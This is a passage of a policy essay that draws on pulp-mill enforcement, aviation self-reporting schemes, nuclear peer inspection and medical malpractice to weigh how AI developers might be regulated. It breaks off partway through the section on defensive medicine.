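Wastewater is easier to measure than a pledge. American pulp and paper mills hold permits that limit the organic matter and suspended solids they may discharge into rivers. Each large mill measures its own discharges and reports them monthly. Employees who falsify the figures risk jail. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) looked for signs of cheating and found no significant link between an inspector's presence and the figures that mills reported.

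One study covered 217 large mills from 1988 to 1996. An additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

Mill managers seem to have treated a neighbour's fine as evidence of how strict the regulator was. Those who had seen many violations go unpunished learned that it was stricter than they had thought. In Haifa, parents may have learned from the fine that the day-care manager was more lenient than they had feared. This may be why companies and parents reacted so differently to sums that were small for both.

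Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, then examined what happened at mills that were already well within the law, using data on 251 mills in 28 states over 14 years. The average mill discharged 38 per cent of the organic matter that its permit allowed and 31 per cent of the solids. In a simple economic model, fines would not change such a mill's behaviour, and would lead a mill in violation to cut its discharges only to the limit.

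Discharges across a state fell by about 7 per cent in the year after a fine, and most of the reduction came from mills already below their limits. The table shows how the distribution of discharges, as percentages of the permitted amount, changed after another mill in the state paid a fine.

| Position in the distribution | Organic matter: usual level | Organic matter: change after a fine | Solids: usual level | Solids: change after a fine |
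|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanest quarter ends at | 17 | −2.6 | 13 | −2.2 |
| Middle | 33 | −2.3 | 25 | −3.5 |
| Dirtiest quarter begins at | 55 | −3.9 | 43 | −5.3 |
| Dirtiest tenth begins at | 75 | −4.1 | 62 | −5.7 |

Even at the threshold of the dirtiest tenth, discharges are within the legal limit. Discharges fell by a larger amount at the dirtier end of the range, but by a larger proportion at the cleaner end. At the threshold of the cleanest quarter, organic discharges fell by roughly 15 per cent of their usual level.

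The thirteen states that fined mills had two to four times as many violations per mill as the fifteen that did not, probably because regulators fine where mills break the rules. To avoid mistaking this pattern for an effect of fines, Shimshack and Ward tracked changes within the same mills, adjusting for the season, the year and each mill's own trend. When they left out the fined mill and simply compared the years before and after a fine, organic discharges still fell by 5.2 per cent and solids by 9.6 per cent. When they randomly shuffled the fines among the mills, the effect disappeared.

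### Does this refute crowding out?

There were only 39 fines in 14 years, or about one for every 15 months that a mill spent in violation. Half were for $9,000 or less, but the average was about $32,700, so the expected fine for a month in violation was around $2,200. The cleanest mills had been doing far more than the law demanded, and they did even more after these fines. This contradicts the effort model, in which penalties this small do the most damage, because any loss of motive should have been most visible at the cleanest mills.

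This is strong evidence against a simple version of crowding out, in which each reminder of punishment makes a company less willing to exceed the rules. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the mere existence of penalties weakens a company's motive. The mills faced permits, inspectors and possible fines throughout the period, so any such loss of motive would have happened years earlier and would be present on both sides of the comparison. Shimshack and Ward's data show that more enforcement works better than less, but not how the mills would have behaved if nobody had ever fined a mill.

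The extra effort may have been purely a precaution against accidental violations. A mill's discharges vary because wastewater treatment relies on micro-organisms, which react to temperature, acidity and light, and many treatment basins are outdoors. Suppose a mill aims for half of its limit, and its monthly discharges follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the limit. It will exceed the limit by accident about once in 13 years. If it aims for 40 per cent instead, that becomes about once in 60 years. A mill that expects the regulator to be strict therefore has good reason to widen its safety margin, even if it cares only about money. The risk was real, as mills that typically discharged less than half of their permitted organic matter committed about half of all organic-matter violations.

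Shimshack and Ward tested this explanation by estimating how likely each mill was to breach its limits by accident. After a fine elsewhere in the state, mills with a higher risk of breaching the limit for organic matter cut their organic discharges more. These mills also cut solids more, but a mill's risk of breaching the limit for solids made no clear difference. The same treatment removes both pollutants, so the reduction in solids was probably a side effect. The risk of accidental breaches and the shared treatment were together enough to explain the response to fines. Shimshack and Ward conclude that traditional economic incentives, not altruism, drove these changes in over-compliance. They don't try to explain why mills stayed so far below their limits in the first place, so a wish to protect rivers could still be part of the reason.

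Penalties indirectly enforced some of the paper mills' beyond-compliance effort, so similar effort by AI companies is a less reliable measure of whether penalties crowd out voluntary commitment. A developer that runs more safety tests than its framework requires after a competitor pays a fine may only want a margin against an accidental breach. Developers can also widen that margin by diluting their promises, which the mills could not do because they could not rewrite their permits.

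### Inspection and threat

Short and Toffel found that close surveillance helped companies keep their commitments, but at the paper mills an additional fine improved compliance much more than an additional inspection. The most likely reason is that regulators already knew a great deal about the mills. They received discharge figures every month and visited each mill about once a year, so another visit added little. Managers had more reason to doubt that regulators would act on a violation, and a fine reduced that doubt. Self-policing produces no monthly figures, so regulators have to inspect a factory to find out whether it really audits itself.

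Inspection and punishment are hard to separate because an inspector under the Clean Air Act can start a process that ends in a fine, so heavy inspection also raises the expected penalty. None of these studies found that surveillance works when it can't lead to consequences. Short and Toffel draw a narrower distinction between a continuing chance of getting caught and a threat that was present when the company made its promise.

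Timing may explain much of the difference. Once a company has made a pledge to satisfy a regulator, it gains nothing more by keeping the pledge unless somebody checks. Inspectors return after the pledge and can see whether the company kept it. A company with no conscience would respond to the pressure to pledge and to the later inspections in the way that Short and Toffel observed, so their result is compatible with crowding out but doesn't require it.

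An AI developer's safety work is more like a factory's self-audits than its discharges. Developers have no agreed monthly figure for how dangerous a model is, and outsiders can see little difference between a developer that follows its safety framework carefully and one that follows it carelessly. A regulator with large fines and no inspectors would depend on developers to report their own breaches.

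## Aviation: limiting punishment to get errors reported

Aviation regulators have long relied on people to report their own breaches. When two airliners pass too close together but land safely, there is no wreckage to investigate, and the controller who misjudged the gap may be the only person who knows why it happened. That controller has good reason to keep quiet if the regulator punishes such mistakes. Regulators still need to be able to punish a pilot who flies drunk, so they usually compromise by promising people that they won't be penalized for certain errors if they report them.

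### Sending reports to an agency that cannot punish

The American version followed a 1974 airline crash. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation found that people in the aviation system were not sharing safety information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to somebody else, so it gave the job to the space agency NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

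The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what went wrong on a form that includes a strip with their identifying details. NASA first checks whether the report involves a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the national accident investigators, with names still attached in both cases. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then time-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes anything else that might identify the people involved before the FAA sees the report.

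The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. If it learns of the violation some other way, perhaps from a radar recording, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified.
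- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. The waiver gives pilots a reason to report in addition to their professional motive, and AOPA notes that they often file to qualify for it. However, pilots have most to gain from filing when they suspect that somebody else noticed the error, so the reports probably over-represent witnessed errors.

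Airlines later set up Aviation Safety Action Programs, through which employees report to their own company. An airline can promise not to discipline a pilot, but it can't promise on its own that the FAA will leave the pilot's certificate alone, and these programmes extend protection to staff who hold one. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international network of airlines, unions and regulators, describes how Alaska Airlines used such a programme for pilots and dispatchers and a separate scheme for most other staff. The separate scheme excluded deliberate disregard for safety and late or dishonest reports. It also allowed discipline for a "series of errors" showing a general lack of care, and defined a series as more than one, so someone who had made two honest mistakes had to trust a manager's judgement.

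American air traffic controllers had no programme of this kind when the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported that their union wanted one. An engineer at a pilots' union said that controllers had never worked in a non-punitive environment. Controllers have since gained their own programme.

### Denmark changes the law

Danish controllers also feared sanctions, and many did not report losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary subcommittee took it up. A new law came into force in August 2001.

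The law gives people who report an occurrence within 72 hours immunity from prosecution and discipline, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who fails to report one risks a fine, and anyone who breaches a reporter's confidentiality commits an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that when a pilot reports a situation that a controller created, the controller is safe from punishment as long as they report it too. Staying silent is risky for both because neither can be sure that the other will do the same.

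Danish air traffic control received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. This 65-fold increase is a poor measure of how much more honest people became, because the new reports included small deviations and technical faults. Reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, or about threefold. Pilots' reports, which had previously carried no protection from prosecution or the press, rose by more than 75 per cent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

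Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time as it introduced immunity, and its air traffic control company briefed its controllers and set up a department with six investigators. The counts can't show how much each change contributed. A duty to report would probably have achieved less without immunity, because controllers would have had to incriminate themselves.

The counts also don't show that flying became safer. Suppose controllers used to report 15 out of 100 losses of separation a year and now report 45. The true number has fallen to 90 if they now report half of all cases, but has risen to 135 if they report a third. Accidents would be a better measure, but Denmark, with about 1,700 registered aircraft, probably has too few for a two-year comparison to mean much. Reports make flying safer only if somebody acts on them. Danish analysts found many cases in which an aircraft might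 have entered a runway without permission, and the authorities took action to prevent them. Denmark's paper gives no figures on whether those cases then became rarer.

### Where to draw the line

The psychologist James Reason helped to popularise the term "just culture" for arrangements like these. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) set out an alternative to blaming everyone or blaming nobody, in which people get credit for providing safety information and know in advance which behaviour is unacceptable. In a foreword to the GAIN guide, Reason writes that aviation organisations using this approach judge only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If that is right, immunity for the other 90 per cent gives up little useful deterrence, because the threat of a fine does not prevent accidental slips.

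GAIN suggests a substitution test for individual cases. An investigator asks someone with similar training and experience whether they would have acted differently in the same circumstances. If the answer is "probably not", blaming the person who made the error serves no purpose.

A sensible limit on punishment does little to encourage reporting if people don't trust the regulator to keep to it. New Zealand's regulator decided to reserve punishment for recklessness, but the country's aviation law also made carelessness an offence. Reporters therefore had to rely on the regulator's discretion, and the regulator believed this was why many people hesitated to report. Courts can also undermine trust. An article in PSQH, a patient safety magazine, describes reporting to confidential systems dropping dramatically, and sometimes stopping completely, after legal proceedings threatened to expose contributors.

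### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

The FAA later applied similar thinking to violations its own inspectors discovered. Before 2015, inspectors could settle a violation informally only if it met eight criteria and posed little risk. The GAO, Congress's spending watchdog, interviewed staff at seven field offices for its audit *Aviation Safety* (2020). Staff at three of them said the old procedure pushed them towards enforcement.

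The FAA announced its Compliance Program in June 2015. Inspectors can now respond to most honest mistakes with counselling, training or a change in procedures if the offender is willing and able to comply. Inspectors must still refer a case for legal enforcement if the conduct was intentional or reckless, if it created an unacceptable risk, or if the offender failed to complete an agreed correction.

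The programme closely resembles the enforcement pyramid that the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Persuasion forms the wide base, followed by warning letters, fines, criminal penalties and, at the top, the suspension and loss of a licence. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up only when a company fails to respond, and moves back down when it cooperates.

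In theory, this avoids much of the problem of crowding out. Companies that want to comply rarely face a threat that could displace their own motive, while the others listen to persuasion because they can see that penalties will follow if it fails. The pyramid can fail if the regulator never escalates, as the day-care managers in Haifa never did, or if the top penalties are so drastic that nobody believes the regulator will use them.

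The FAA's penalties appear to escalate more sharply for individuals than for companies. Between 2012 and 2019, its median civil penalty was generally between $5,000 and $6,000, which would hardly matter to an airline. The median certificate suspension rose from 60 to 90 days, and losing a certificate for that long would certainly affect a pilot. The median civil penalty covers offenders of every size, so it may understate the fines that large companies paid.

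### Did the new approach work?

It changed what inspectors did. The GAO audit found that administrative actions, such as warning letters, fell from more than 6,000 in 2012 to fewer than 2,000 in 2019. Legal enforcement actions fell only slightly, so the formal measures the FAA replaced were mostly its mildest. The drop was proportionally much larger in the office that oversees aircraft manufacturers, where enforcement actions of both kinds fell from 280 to 28.

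It is less clear whether flying became safer. Officials in five of the seven field offices thought compliance had improved, and eight of the thirteen industry associations and other organisations interviewed thought the programme was effective. One airline voluntarily reported that it had repeatedly installed incorrect parts. FAA staff traced some of the errors to an overly complicated parts catalogue, and the airline reported fewer errors after a fix. But companies have a reason to like a policy that reduces their fines, and the FAA had not evaluated the programme across the agency. Its officials pointed to a continuing fall in fatal accidents but accepted that the programme was not the only cause.

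The Transportation Department's inspector general found cases in which the FAA had failed to escalate to tougher measures. One airline's maintenance provider missed required inspections for 20 months. FAA inspectors responded with compliance actions and never moved to enforcement, although the agency's guidance called for it. Another airline flew for nearly two years with many aircraft out of compliance with weight and balance rules.

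According to GAO, the FAA had completed four years of annual assessments by May 2025 but had reported the results only internally. After a decade of the programme, there is therefore no published evidence that it reduced accidents. The reports of missed escalation also cover only a few cases and don't show how often the old approach failed in the same way.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's record is the strongest evidence in aviation against relying on a company's candour. The FAA lets some manufacturers do part of the work of certifying their own aircraft, through an internal unit that reviews designs and issues approvals on the agency's behalf. Boeing had such a unit when it developed the 737 MAX, an airliner with new flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically.

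A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The Fifth Circuit appeals court, which later reviewed the case against Boeing, attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about those changes.

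Boeing admitted responsibility and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors filed the charge but held off pursuing it for three years while Boeing met conditions. The agreement cost the company more than $2.5 billion. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) breaks this down into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, only about a tenth of the total.

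On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel covering an unused door opening came off a 737 MAX in flight. In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the families' lawyer describes the incident as exposing Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations under the agreement. In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement, but its stated reason was that the company had failed to run a proper programme for preventing and detecting fraud.

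The department negotiated a guilty plea with Boeing instead of going to trial, but the court rejected the plea in December 2024, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The two sides then signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, saying that the deal failed to secure the accountability that public safety required but that he had no authority to refuse. The Fifth Circuit denied the families' petitions in March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case.

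### Lenience, weak inspection or commercial pressure?

Lenience is the least convincing explanation for the crashes themselves. The FAA certified the MAX's flight-control system in 2015 and 2016 without finding its flaws, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), and a regulator can be too lenient only about violations it knows of. The Compliance Program was also new at the time, and GAO's audit did not examine delegated certification, so the fall in enforcement against manufacturers doesn't show that gentler treatment encouraged Boeing to mislead anyone.

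The evidence for weak inspection is stronger. The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process, but that the process was inadequate. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* lists the FAA's incomplete understanding of Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, gaps in communication, and weak oversight of the Boeing unit to which the FAA had delegated certification work. FAA staff would have been harder to mislead if they had understood MCAS themselves.

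Commercial pressure gave Boeing's employees a reason to conceal information, and weak inspection gave them a good chance of succeeding. Removing either might have been enough to prevent the concealment. The Star's *U.S. Justice Department fines Boeing 2.5 bln USD for coverup* (2021) quotes a prosecutor who said, when the 2021 agreement was announced, that Boeing's employees had chosen "profit over candor". This is a prosecutor's description of a settled case, so it should carry less weight than a finding after trial, but it fits the admitted facts.

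Lenience becomes more relevant after 2021. The deferred prosecution agreement was near the top of the pyramid of penalties, one step below a criminal trial. Prosecutors found that Boeing had breached the agreement, yet the company avoided a conviction, though it had to pay more and hire a consultant of its own choosing. A conviction may have been too drastic to use against a manufacturer on which so many airlines and workers depend. If so, other companies that governments regard as indispensable could reasonably expect similar treatment.

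There is still a case for protecting people who report honest errors, because the FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations. But a promise designed for pilots may not work as well for their employers. Pilots rarely profit from an error, and they are aboard the aircraft when it happens. A company may save months by hiding a problem, and its executives are usually not on the aircraft.

### Would this work with a handful of AI companies?

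The aviation schemes have several features that AI regulators could copy. People know before they report which acts aren't protected from punishment. They must report within days, before they can work out whether anyone noticed, and in Denmark failing to report is illegal. The protection covers what they report, but investigators can still use radar recordings or other witnesses. Danish investigators also acknowledge each report and explain their conclusions, which gives controllers some reason to think that the next report will be worth the trouble.

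A scheme for companies would also need to take back the money they saved by breaking a rule, as the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy allows. Otherwise an AI developer could skip an expensive safety test, gain a few weeks on its competitors and then avoid a penalty by reporting it. Even if a regulator waived its penalty, others could still sue a developer that disclosed an incident.

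Removing names from reports protects reporters better when more people could have written them. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders and received 3,617 reports in 2002, so a report without a name could usually have come from many people. If one of five AI developers reports that its newest model gave useful advice about a pathogen during a test in March, removing the company's name hides very little. Specialists could often guess the company from the details, and removing those as well might leave nothing worth learning.

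Limited immunity doesn't require a large number of reporters, because it can protect people whose identity the regulator already knows. The FAA applies its waiver to pilots it has caught, and Danish investigators know who wrote each report. A regulator could make a similar promise to five companies, or even to one. It could also accept confidential reports from individual employees, who are far more numerous, as long as the reports don't show an employer which small team they came from. Aviation's experience applies more easily to those employees than to the companies, because most of the evidence on reporting comes from pilots and controllers describing their own mistakes.

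## Nuclear power: peer inspection with a regulator behind it

American nuclear power companies inspect one another's plants, and a chief executive whose plant does badly has to explain why to the other chief executives. The companies set up this system after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit funded by its members.

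Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the first in-depth account of what followed and describes it as a surprising success for self-regulation. Officials said that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The utilities came together partly because they saw the unsafe companies among them as a threat to all. The accident kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades, which hurt careful companies too. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the Oil Spill Commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how the institute works.

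### Grades in a private room

About 20 people inspect each plant every two years. A third of them are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. They study data from the site for two weeks, spend two weeks at the plant and then write up and review their findings. INPO pays industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

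INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). At a yearly conference, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 must explain the grade on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. In 2010, about 40 per cent of plants had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4.

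The public never sees the grades. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), members also agree not to use INPO's information for commercial advantage and to keep its documents out of litigation. These restrictions make candour less risky but also prevent outsiders from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some inspections as too lax and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

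Plant owners insure their own property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry mutual company that sees INPO's assessments and charges better-rated plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would probably lose this insurance. INPO can also suspend an unresponsive member, but had not done so by 2007. It does send inspectors, however, which Responsible Care did not do in the 1990s.

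INPO can't order a plant to close, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator that licenses reactors, can. The two bodies meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant.

### Peach Bottom

In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a director of Philadelphia Electric about the utility's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). The letter shows, with dates, how long the company could ignore its peers.

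In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found performance declining and told the company's two top executives that standards and accountability were weak. They returned a year later, earlier than usual, and gave the plant a 5. At the meeting to discuss the results, managers were so defensive that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. The NRC had reached a similar view. Its June 1986 assessment mentioned "a sense of complacency", and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November. The company drew up two improvement plans, and INPO raised the grade to 4 at its next evaluation.

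The company had also hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control-room operators more professional. The engineers told management about the operators' conduct and, when that failed, told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency heard on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours; the other was already down for refuelling. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) states that the agency acted because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the plant would operate safely, and it did not have to show that anyone had been harmed.

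The company's own investigators heard allegations that almost every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

The Oil Spill Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's chronology suggests that the engineers prompted it. INPO had given the plant a 5, its lowest grade, 15 months before the shutdown. In 1986 that grade led to more visits and letters, although by 2010 it was supposed to trigger a shutdown.

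The shutdown did not immediately change the company's leadership. Philadelphia Electric asked INPO to form a panel of industry advisers, then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate warned a board committee that the NRC might well approve the plan, but that the improvements probably wouldn't last because headquarters had not changed. In September 1987 the NRC's commissioners also refused to accept that the trouble was confined to the plant, and INPO gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5. At a meeting that October, the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

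Pate pointed out in the January letter that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. Pate asked the company to share the letter with every director, the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". Five days later Austin resigned, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, and its staff said that the changes had addressed the "root causes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

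### Did peer pressure need the regulator?

At Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric changed its position only when the NRC ordered the plant closed. By then, INPO had pressed the company for 27 months, and the company had agreed in November 1984 that its insurer could have INPO's evaluation reports. The NRC had also warned the company repeatedly, and had held the power to close the plant throughout. The American paper mills similarly responded to fines but not to formal notices that carried none.

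But the order alone was not enough. Nine months into the shutdown, mostly the same managers still held the key posts. INPO could criticize the company's leadership in terms that other utilities, the insurer and the board would take seriously, and the executives left only after it did. The NRC was also rejecting the company's explanations by then, so it is unclear from this case how much each contributed to the change.

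Peach Bottom may make peer pressure look less effective than it is, because quiet successes attract less attention than a scandal. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the Oil Spill Commission that in its first 15 years the institute had persuaded some companies to close plants or delay start-ups until they fixed safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. But the NRC backed INPO in those cases too, so American experience can't show what peer inspection would achieve without a regulator. Ellis called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient" in a later presentation, and the commission's co-chair wanted any version for oil to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported.

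There is also a hint of crowding out. The NRC found in its 1986 assessment that Peach Bottom's managers focused on compliance instead of root causes. After the shutdown the company planned so many new monitors, committees and outside reviewers that Pate thought they would undermine the managers who were supposed to be accountable. He believed the company was using its idea of what the NRC wanted as a "crutch", and that a strong management could satisfy the NRC without one. This looks more like a company putting effort into whatever a regulator can see than like a loss of conscience.

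### Better performance, with several causes

Across the industry, plants increasingly did more than regulations required while the NRC had the power to close any of them. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their 1980s levels. Output has stayed high, at 92.7 per cent of the maximum in 2025 (Neill 2026).

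These figures don't show how much INPO contributed, because every American operator joined, leaving no comparison group. High output is also an ambiguous sign of safety, since a plant can raise its output by postponing an inspection. Automatic shutdowns are a better sign, because each one usually means something has gone wrong.

Tougher regulation probably contributed. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds evidence that plants became safer because the industry lost the favourable regulatory and political treatment it had enjoyed after 1954. Owners also replaced ageing equipment, such as the steam generators whose leaking tubes had caused many stoppages. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

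Operators also had a financial reason to follow INPO's advice. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that goes from 63 to 91 per cent of its maximum output produces about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth almost $100 million at an illustrative price of $40 each. Much of INPO's advice on maintenance and training would therefore have paid for itself, whereas a test that delays the launch of an AI model does not.

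### Davis-Besse

Both systems failed at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors were worried enough about corrosion there to prepare an emergency shutdown order. Senior officials held off, partly because they did not want to hurt the plant's finances, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. When workers checked the reactor in February 2002, they found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the vessel's steel.

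INPO's inspections had not prevented the failure, even though similar leaks had caused several notable events since the early 1980s, some of them involving corrosion. Once the hole was found, INPO spread the lesson quickly. It sent every plant an analysis of the failure, checked that each had acted on it, and in 2003 began separate visits to look for such leaks.

Years later, in 2005, the NRC fined the operator, FirstEnergy, $5.45 million. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. It accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing that the reactor was safe to keep running, so the risk of a penalty had not stopped them.

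The NRC took a week to close Peach Bottom but hesitated over Davis-Besse. One difference is that witnesses had seen the operators sleeping at Peach Bottom, while nobody had yet seen the hole at Davis-Besse. An AI regulator would more often face a case like Davis-Besse, where it had to decide whether to stop a profitable product because of a danger that its staff suspected but couldn't demonstrate. A regulator also needs enough independence to make that decision. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 roundtable discussed how developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence.

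### When the inspectors are competitors

One AI developer's failure would not always hurt the others. A catastrophe would probably bring restrictions on all of them, as Three Mile Island did for reactors, but after a smaller failure customers might move to a competitor. Most households in the 1980s could not switch electricity companies, so a utility gained little from a neighbouring utility's troubles and lost little by lending it an engineer.

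Companies can compete and still cooperate on safety. When some utilities later began to compete, they kept sharing safety information through INPO but kept cost and marketing data private. Separating safety information from commercial secrets would be harder for AI developers, because a visiting expert who examined how a model was trained would learn much of what makes it valuable. The head of the American offshore drilling regulator raised a similar concern about oil companies' proprietary technology.

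INPO's inspectors also inspected reactors of a few known designs at fixed sites, and their standards drew on decades of operating experience. A two-year inspection cycle suits a reactor, but a frontier developer can release several models in that time, and experts still disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a model from finance instead. Stock exchanges and FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers, write and enforce rules for their members under a government agency's supervision. A similar body for AI could require expert testing before release, so that a careful developer would not lose customers to one that skipped it. Each company would have a board seat alongside independent directors whom the agency had to approve, and the companies would lend staff to help write audit rules. Mark concedes that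 the industry might capture such a body but argues that the industry already influences policy through less visible lobbying.

Finance has a mixed record with self-regulation. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". The economists Wolak and Taylor have asked what financial regulators could learn from INPO's monitoring.

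A purely private agreement risks violating American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. A pact to hold back any model that failed a common test could look like such an agreement, and a safety motive might not protect it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work.

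Government supervision can help protect an industry body from antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed exchange members to fix their commissions because the SEC had authority over the rates and actively reviewed them. An AI body would therefore have a stronger defense if Congress gave an agency the power to approve and change its rules. Without such a law, developers could probably still share test methods and incident reports at fairly low legal risk. An agreement on when to release a model would do more to stop them racing one another, but would be much harder to defend in court.

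## Medicine: lawsuits, silence and safer anaesthesia

American patients can sue a doctor or hospital whose carelessness has injured them. Damages, unlike a fine, go to the injured person, and no regulator has to notice the error first. But the patient must suspect an error, find a lawyer and prove the case, and someone who was already ill may never suspect that an error harmed them.

Few injured patients get that far. MDedge, a medical news site, cites a Harvard study that found one malpractice claim for every 7.6 hospital injuries caused by negligence. Even if every claim had involved negligence and succeeded, hospitals would have paid for only about 13 per cent of those injuries.

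Liability could therefore have opposite effects. Doctors who fear lawsuits may hide their mistakes and order tests mainly to protect themselves, while hospitals that have to pay for injuries may spend money on preventing them. Both can happen in the same hospital, because it can pay less either by keeping quiet about injuries or by having fewer of them.

### Silence and extra tests

*Apology laws and malpractice liability* (Fields, Mello and Kachalia, 2020) says that defence lawyers and insurers traditionally advised doctors not to disclose errors. Doctors often want to apologise but may keep quiet because they fear a claim (*The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice*, 2021). Some would probably stay silent even if nobody could sue them. *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) says that people naturally minimise what went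 wrong and hope it will blow over.

Defensive medicine means tests or treatments that a doctor orders mainly to protect against a lawsuit. Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues surveyed 889 Israeli specialists for *Defensive Medicine in Israel* (2012), and 60 per cent said they practised it, though doctors who resent lawsuits have some reason to exaggerate. In the United States, emergency departments admit more patients with low-risk chest pain in places where malpractice claims are common (*Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*), but those places may differ in other ways.

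*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) provides a better test by studying the US military's health system, where patients' right to sue depends on who they are and where they are treated.

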